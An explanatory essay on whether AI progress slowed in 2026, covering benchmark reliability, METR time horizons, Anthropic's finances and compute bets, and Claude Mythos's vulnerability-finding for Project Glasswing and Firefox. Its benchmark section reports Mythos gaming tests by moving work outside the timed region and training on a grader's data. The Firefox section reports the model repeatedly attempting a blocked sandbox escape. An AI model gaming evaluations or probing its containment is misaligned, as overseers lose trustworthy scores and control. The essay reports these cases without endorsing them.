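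Outsiders can't easily tell whether each gain costs more than the last, because developers publish their prices but rarely their costs. Prices have been falling. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster. That is some evidence against rising costs, although Anthropic may have accepted a smaller margin.

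### How single tests wear out

Most tests have a maximum score, and progress seems to slow as models approach it. Suppose a model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty, and its score follows a standard S-curve. Four equal increases in ability take the score to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the gain from each increase shrinks from 23 points to 3. Anthropic dropped the tests with a maximum score from its automated research evaluations of Mythos because they no longer distinguished recent models from one another.

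Leaked questions cause the opposite error, because a model can score well by remembering questions and answers that got into its training data. A wrong answer key keeps good models below 100%, so they seem to stall, while a badly written scoring program can reward a model for cheating. In the training-speed test, Mythos sometimes moved work outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting test, it found the data the grader used and trained on it. Anthropic caught and excluded these runs.

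SWE-bench Verified, long the standard measure of coding ability, had several of these problems. It gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the model's repair. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the hidden tests OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Neither a flat nor a rising score on such a test shows whether models are improving.

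Other tests have similar faults. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one and judged three flawed. It could not judge the other four because too little about them had been published.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task a model can complete, rather than giving a percentage score. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses an average of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

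The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and a model usually finishes them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

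METR calculates error bars by refitting the curve to many random samples of the results. The error bars are widest for the best models, because few tasks are long enough for those models to fail. The shortage of long tasks also makes the estimates sensitive to how METR analyses the results. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

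From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Recent gains have at times been faster. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours, more than five times GPT-5's horizon six months earlier. That implies a doubling every two and a half months, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

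Over the eight months from April to December 2026, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 4, compared with about 2.2 for one that doubles every seven months. A 12-hour horizon would therefore reach 48 hours at the faster rate and about 26 hours at the slower one.

METR's tasks couldn't distinguish these outcomes. When METR added an early version of Mythos to the chart on 8 May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. So the best-known measure of AI progress became unreliable at the top of its range within weeks of Amodei's lunch. METR also said on the same page that it had seen no evidence that exponential growth was slowing, which supports Amodei up to that point.

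In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Some doublings in task length may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So the chart overstates how much models improved while their time horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes. But this effect can't explain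 the rapid growth from GPT-5 onwards, since those models were already well past 30 minutes.

### The Capabilities Index before and after April

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the common scale of Ho and colleagues, which can still measure progress after models score near the maximum on an old test. If the index rises by the same number of points each year, progress is steady.

Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the index has risen faster since early 2024, around the time people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability, including the index and METR's horizon, and found a clear acceleration in several that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. It warned that progress might not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

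A long wait for a new leader can also be misleading. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4, released in March 2023, spent longer at the top of the index than any other model. Someone watching only the top score could have mistaken that period for a plateau, just before progress sped up.

Several companies have traded places at the top since April 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. By late October, Mantell and Stewart reported Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Scores can shift when Epoch AI adds results and recalculates the scale, so a difference of a point or two between leading models means little, and a growth rate based on a few months of such differences is even less informative.

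METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 is better evidence for this period. Even if the scores jumped once at Mythos and then rose at the old pace, progress hadn't fallen below its earlier rate. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out this single-jump explanation.

### The bend that Anthropic reported with Mythos

Anthropic had already noticed the change in April. The Mythos system card introduced the AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To measure the change, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its best models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divided the second slope by the first. It tried three dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

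The range is wide because there were few models on either side of the break and because most of the tests were too easy to measure Mythos's score precisely. Anthropic was confident that the line had bent upwards but added, "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models."

Anthropic attributed the bend to human work. It interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify, and they said the AI models available at the time had given them little help. The company kept the details secret and admitted that the interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public.

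Anthropic staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But the company estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, because testing promising ideas still required compute. Several early claims that Mythos had made a major discovery also turned out to be overstated when the company looked into them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

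METR later thought AI caused most of the acceleration, but it was looking at data up to October. Anthropic's explanation matters for judging the interview because a human breakthrough may not be repeated. In April the company had good grounds for saying progress wasn't slowing, but much weaker grounds for expecting the faster pace to last.

### Results since the interview

The most direct test of whether new models are more useful is to give them to people doing the same job. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Opus 4.6, from February, or Fable 5, from June. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The study was small and covered a single task with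 an easily measured result, but the two models were released only four months apart.

Later models improved again. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

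Coding tests have become harder as models have improved. In late October, the software company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them, a stricter standard than passing hidden tests. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic gave in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The test is too new to show a trend, but scores still have room to rise.

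The biggest surprises came in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these problems, which mathematicians had left open.

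On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week.

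We can't calculate a growth rate from a famous proof, since there is only one Riemann hypothesis and nobody knows how much easier it would have had to be for a model to succeed in April. But these results would be very strange if AI's mathematical ability had levelled off in the spring. They also come from an area where AI is unusually strong. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points on a version of the index limited to mathematics, compared with 164 for software engineering.

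### Where progress is slower

Even within mathematics, some work has gone less smoothly. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its *rank* measures how rich its supply of solutions in whole numbers and fractions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains that the searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. They raised the record quickly, but by extending an existing idea, and mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have a limit.

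Judgement is a more general weakness. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that models struggled to learn from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly.

Epoch AI also gave models its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with both models' successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six models she tested met the standard expected of an employee.

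These results show where AI is weak, but they don't measure how fast it is improving. Models were also poor at coding shortly before they became good at it. To show a slowdown, someone would have to give similar tasks to successive models and find that the gains were shrinking, and most of these tests are too new for that.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comes closest to making the case that AI progress is slowing. He uses figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on AI agents working inside the company. Extrapolating from the Capabilities Index, he calculates that by September the best models should have been able to complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. OpenAI's central estimate for its own work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter. That estimate also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

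Performance in the same data is very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. The agents are therefore unreliable on short tasks, even though they can often complete long ones.

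Much of the gap Naam describes comes from using different kinds of tasks. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear definition of success, while an employee may leave out much of what matters or ask for something impossible. His point about growth is more serious, because unclear instructions alone wouldn't explain why the gap widened. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's figures could be growing at a constant rate that is lower than forecasters expected, which wouldn't be a slowdown.

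### Was Amodei right?

Amodei's statement "We don't see anything slowing down" was accurate in April 2026 for work that a computer or an expert can readily check. Evidence from outside Anthropic supports it. METR's time horizons were still growing exponentially, Epoch AI's index had been rising faster for two years, and the losses that OpenAI later published show pretraining progress speeding up from February. If anything, Amodei understated Anthropic's own findings, since the Mythos system card reported an upward bend in the trend.

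Amodei's claim has also held up as a forecast for the next eight months on work that can be checked. None of the measures that cover the periods before and after April shows slower progress afterwards, and Anthropic's models appear to have improved faster. The size of that increase is less clear, because the time horizon moved outside the measurable range in May and the top scores on the index are too close together.

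In April, nobody had a good enough series of measurements to say whether AI progress was slowing on work that depends on judgement, and Amodei offered none. Naam's comparison is a reason to doubt that AI is improving as quickly at messy work as at mathematics and code, but it is not yet evidence that progress on messy work has slowed. METR and Epoch AI only began testing this kind of work systematically in the autumn of 2026, so they will need several more generations of models before they can calculate a growth rate.

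## Who pays for the compute, and whether it is a bubble

Some people who call AI investment a bubble expect models to stop improving, at least at any price a buyer would pay. Others expect models to keep improving but think the revenue will come too late to cover the debts that companies take on to build data centres, so a company could be right about the technology and still run out of money. Amodei's rainbow remark addresses only the first concern.

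The evidence so far favours Amodei's view of how capable the models will become, although each further gain from compute alone takes a growing multiple of the compute used for the last one. He has also described the danger of getting the timing wrong more clearly than most of his critics have.

### Ordering data centres before the revenue exists

In December 2025 Amodei told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin that AI companies face a "cone of uncertainty", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. A developer has to commit to a data centre one to two years before it opens, without knowing how much it will be selling by then. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and can't pay if it orders too much. Amodei said Anthropic bought only what it could afford "even in the 10th percentile" scenario, one worse than nine out of ten outcomes. He accused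 some rivals of "YOLOing" ("you only live once"), or betting everything on optimistic assumptions. He refused to say whom he meant, though he and Sorkin had just been discussing Sam Altman's spending plans at OpenAI.

In February 2026, Amodei described a simplified model of the problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A company spends $100 billion a year on compute and plans to use half for training and half for serving customers. Serving customers brings in $150 billion, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. But it has to buy the compute before it knows what demand will be. If customers want only half as much as planned, revenue falls to $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, though it has plenty of spare compute for research. If they want 50% more than planned, profit rises to $125 billion, but less compute is left for research. In this model, a profit is mostly a sign that the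 developer underestimated demand.

Buying compute to meet forecast demand becomes very risky when demand is growing very fast. Anthropic entered 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after two years of roughly tenfold growth. Two more such years would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion a year of compute on that basis and revenue came to even $800 billion, no hedge on earth could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold growth instead of tenfold would also bankrupt it.

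His example assumes that the company spends all its expected revenue on compute. In his simplified model, compute costs only two-thirds of revenue, so a company expecting $1 trillion in revenue would order about $667 billion of compute a year. With fivefold growth, revenue at the end of 2027 would be running at $250 billion a year, $417 billion less than the compute bill. If revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would match the bill in a little over seven months, after a total shortfall of about $150 billion. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, that would take 17 months and the shortfall would reach about $340 billion.

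In both cases the company eventually earns its $1 trillion. It survives only if someone lends it the difference just after it misses its forecast by 75%. Amodei preferred to risk having too little compute to serve all his customers.

### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Once Anthropic prepared to list its shares, outsiders could compare this reasoning with its accounts. It published its third-quarter results in an amended prospectus on 2 November 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The table adds the two previous quarters, using the more detailed figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

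| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Growth if sustained for a year | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | – | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 36-fold | $974 million profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6-fold | $567 million loss |

The annual figures are quarterly growth compounded over four quarters. Third-quarter growth was 46.7% before rounding, and 1.467 to the fourth power is 4.6.

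That is slightly below the fivefold growth in Amodei's bankruptcy example, but Anthropic had a large head start. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, while a steady tenfold rise over the year from $10 billion would have brought it to about $43 billion. One more quarter of 47% growth would take it to about $100 billion a year, roughly where the tenfold rise would end. Amodei had also guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. The slowdown matters more for 2027, because compute that Anthropic ordered in the spring will arrive then.

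Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. A further $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

The short-term contracts complicate Amodei's simplified model, in which a company that underestimates demand makes more money. Anthropic presumably needed the extra compute because it hadn't reserved enough in advance, and paying the premium helped push it into a loss. Underestimating demand can therefore cost money too, though a few billion dollars is far less than ordering too much would cost.

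The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 and may take ten shares instead of repayment. If the shares rise from $10 to $30, the note is worth $300, and the borrower records a $200 loss although no money has left the company. The charge therefore grew because Anthropic had become more valuable. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, since the lender gets shares below their market price, but the charge doesn't affect whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Over nine months the company lost $104 billion, and the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of that to a similar accounting adjustment.

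Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so serving the existing models was very profitable. Amodei had described this pattern on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that each model earns back its own costs, but the company can still lose money because it is already paying for a much more expensive successor. Patel replied that a developer that stopped training successors would keep its profits for about two months, until a rival had a better model.

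### Promises to pay and customers who can leave

On 2 November Anthropic put its future spending commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the stated total. Together these exceed $1 trillion. A year earlier, Anthropic's headline plan was to spend $50 billion on American data centres.

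The payments run until 2045, so the total overstates the immediate danger. Anthropic looks very unlikely to go bankrupt within a year. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, roughly what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

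Anthropic will need to grow to pay for the years after that. It expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall before the end of 2030, which leaves about $117 billion a year from October 2027 onwards. If compute takes two-thirds of revenue, as in Amodei's model, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $176 billion a year, or 2.6 times its third-quarter rate. It has just grown twelvefold in a year, so it could easily manage that. But it will sign new contracts in the meantime, so the amount it needs will rise.

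Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic owes much of its compute bill however little its customers use. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, barely 1% of what it has since promised its suppliers. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts.

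Anthropic's growth also comes largely from existing customers using more. Rijo puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. That is strong evidence that they find Claude useful, but they can reduce their usage as quickly as they increased it. By June some businesses were already objecting to their AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

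Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's compute commitments pass Amodei's own test, because he hasn't published his 10th-percentile forecast. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet those commitments, which is hard to reconcile with the company being safe in almost every scenario.

### Spending across the industry

Anthropic rents most of its compute from companies that are spending even more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

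Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their spending plans during 2026. In February, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on buildings and equipment that year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion (Ma, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, 2026). By October the figures were about $220 billion, $205 billion and $145 billion, and Microsoft planned to spend about $170 billion (Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, 2026). Together, the four companies planned to spend about $740 billion, some 80% more than they spent in 2025.

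Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. Both are very profitable and can continue like this for years if lenders are willing. Technology companies used to pay for data centres out of profits, but they now increasingly borrow. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before.

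### Shortages of chips, memory and power

Physical supply, as well as money, limits how much compute AI companies can buy. Amodei told Patel that one reason Anthropic hadn't ordered $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027 was that "it can't be produced". He estimated that the industry would build 10–15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and expected that figure to triple each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. It would also need more than half as much electricity as US power stations now produce on average, so power is at least as serious an obstacle as finance.

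Memory chips are already scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and long-term supply agreements take about half of available memory capacity, and expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). The most advanced processors come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan. Amodei thought an invasion that destroyed them was one of the few events that could delay powerful AI by a decade.

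Shortages weaken the case that there is a bubble in some ways and strengthen it in others. They make it harder to build far more than customers want, and they keep older chips valuable because buyers can't easily get new ones. But a company that has borrowed to buy chips still owes interest while it waits for a building or a power connection. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) names uncertainty about the pace of data-centre development as one cause of recent swings in share prices.

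### The case that it is a bubble

The investor Paul Kedrosky and other critics have compared the data-centre boom with the building of the railways, but they stress that track lasts for decades, while an AI chip may be obsolete within a few years. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips that bring in $15 billion a year after running costs. If the chips last six years, they cost $10 billion a year and the company makes an annual profit of $5 billion. If they last only three, the annual cost rises to $20 billion and the company loses $5 billion a year. Rapid progress makes old chips lose value faster, because the new ones are much better. Even if AI keeps improving as Amodei expects, those who lent money against older chips could lose money.

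Critics also object to circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that agrees to buy $30 billion of its chips. The chipmaker can then forecast higher sales, which raises its share price and makes further investment easier. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and the orders, and anyone who lent to the chipmaker because of those orders suffers too. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) counts 14 such deals since 2023. Investors and lenders put in about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, and received commitments for $1.4 trillion of future revenue.

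Anthropic has arrangements of this kind. Google is an investor in Anthropic, which has committed to buying about $121.3 billion of Google's cloud services. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets. Such conditions would protect Google, but Anthropic could lose the money just when it needed it. The chip company Broadcom is covering some of Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes. The 9% interest on these notes is added to the debt instead of being payable in cash. If Anthropic left the full amount outstanding for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

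Much of the industry's other borrowing is hard to see. A technology company may ask a separate company to borrow the money for a data centre, then lease the building and guarantee part of the debt. The loan doesn't appear among the technology company's debts, although that company may have to pay if things go wrong. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion and calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said one danger is that profits will arrive late. Amodei described the same danger to Patel, but Bailey was talking about the financial system as a whole.

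Breakthroughs have done little to reassure investors. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week that ended with Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though share prices later partly recovered.

### How well the replies work

The best argument against a bubble is that the demand exists. Customers paid Anthropic twelve times as much in the third quarter as a year earlier, and it had to rent extra computers at a premium to serve them, whereas spare compute would be cheap in a glut. Vamvakidis and Wu also say the companies behind the boom have had exceptional earnings growth, which distinguishes them from companies with little to sell. Circular financing does less harm if customers outside the circle eventually pay for what the developers buy.

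Investors also remained willing to supply money. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than twice its valuation at the time of Amodei's lunch. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that its shares rose on their first day of trading in November even as American share indexes fell to seven-month lows. But bubbles also have enthusiastic buyers, so this shows only that Anthropic can still raise money.

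PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's May valuation required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. To reach that from its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would have to grow by about 50–60% a year, which is ambitious for a company of its size but far slower than its recent growth. PitchBook also assumed a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40–50%. It estimated that a fair valuation would be at least 70% lower if the margin fell below 35%. Investors who are right about revenue could therefore still lose most of their money if competition drove prices down.

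Amodei expects AI companies to be able to profit despite competition. He told Patel that AI would resemble cloud computing, where entry costs so much that only three or four companies compete. He referred to a Cournot equilibrium, in which a small group of companies keeps prices above cost because each limits its supply, knowing that supplying more would lower the price for everyone, itself included. He added that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. His argument is plausible while only a few companies can build a leading model, though companies do not appear to be limiting supply now, since they are rushing to add capacity.

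Amodei also acknowledged that it could fail if AI models become able to build other AI models, because the ability to make them could then spread throughout the economy, leaving no developer with much protection from competitors. He expected that to happen well after his "country of geniuses" arrives and thought it might even be good for the world. Anthropic's payments for compute run until 2045.

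## Claude Mythos and the finding of unknown software flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, ten days before the Financial Times interview appeared. The company hadn't specifically trained the model to attack software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes its skill at doing so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. If that is right, the continued progress Amodei expects from scaling will also make AI better at breaking into computers, whether or not developers want that.

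### From flaw to repair

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to do harm, for example by crashing the program or stealing data. If the people who could fix the mistake don't know about it, it is a *zero-day vulnerability*, because they have had zero days to fix it. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability in an attack.

Researchers find vulnerabilities by reading code or by *fuzzing*, feeding software huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. They then have to confirm that the problem is real, work out whether an attacker could reach it, and rate how serious it is. An attacker then builds an exploit, often by combining several vulnerabilities, because modern browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection. A defender can skip that step and report the problem privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers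 write and release a fix, called a patch, which users then have to install. Researchers usually publish the details 90 days after the discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first.

Finding flaws faster helps both attackers and defenders, but building exploits faster mainly helps attackers, because a maintainer can fix a flaw that nobody has exploited.

### Anthropic's evidence

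Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, for 27 years. It would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. Mythos found it in a batch of about a thousand attempts that cost less than $20,000 in total. The successful attempt cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which attempt would succeed.

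Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought attackers would struggle to do much with it, even though it had been so hard to find.

Anthropic's comparison of Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, is more alarming. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits only twice. Mythos did so 181 times. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched these flaws, and the test ran the engine without the browser's other protections. In a second test, Anthropic ran both models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Mythos gained complete control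 of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 didn't gain complete control of any.

Anthropic checked the findings in stages. Most were errors in how programs handle memory, which a standard tool can detect when the program runs. Another copy of Mythos then read each report and filtered out trivial problems, and outside contractors examined reports of the most serious flaws before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 such reports.

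More than 99% of the flaws still had no patch in April, so Anthropic couldn't safely describe them. For some, it published a *hash*, a short code calculated from the text of its report on the flaw. Any change to the report would change the code, so outsiders can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had written the report by April, but not that the flaw is real.

### The 271 flaws in Firefox

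Mozilla supplied the first detailed evidence from outside Anthropic. In *The zero-days are numbered*, it announced that version 150 of its Firefox browser contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities Mythos had found. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

Two weeks later, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) listed 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-severity flaw. Counting those found by any method, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

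The jump from 22 to 271 exaggerates the difference between the models. Between the two efforts, Mozilla built a system that ran many copies of a model at once, had them test suspected flaws, and removed duplicate reports. Mozilla credits both this system and the better models. It had already found "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities by running Opus 4.6 in the new system. Nobody has published how many flaws each model finds in the same version of Firefox with the same tools, which would separate the two causes.

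A high-severity flaw in Firefox usually isn't enough on its own to take over someone's computer. The browser confines each website to a restricted process called a sandbox, and an attacker normally needs at least one more flaw to get out. Mozilla rarely builds exploits to see whether an attack would work, because it would rather spend the time on repairs. According to Mozilla's records, the model also repeatedly tried one way of escaping the sandbox that an earlier redesign had blocked.

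Mozilla concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." An attacker needs only one flaw, so attackers have an advantage while flaws take a lot of work to find and defenders can't find them all. If finding flaws becomes easy, defenders can in principle find every one. Mozilla believes the number of flaws is finite, because people designed Firefox so that other people could understand it, and Mythos found nothing that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

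The argument is convincing for a browser with a large paid team. But programmers keep adding code, and with it new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching. Mozilla itself warns that software written with a lot of AI help could become too complicated for people to understand.

### Who could use Mythos

Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and committed up to $100 million in free usage. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

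Mythos's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic limited its release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start before other companies built similar models.

Defenders keep their head start only as long as attackers can't use the model. News outlets reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. The June expansion of the programme helped more defenders but made the model harder to protect, because each new member has employees and contractors who could leak access. Anthropic said new members would have to meet its security requirements first.

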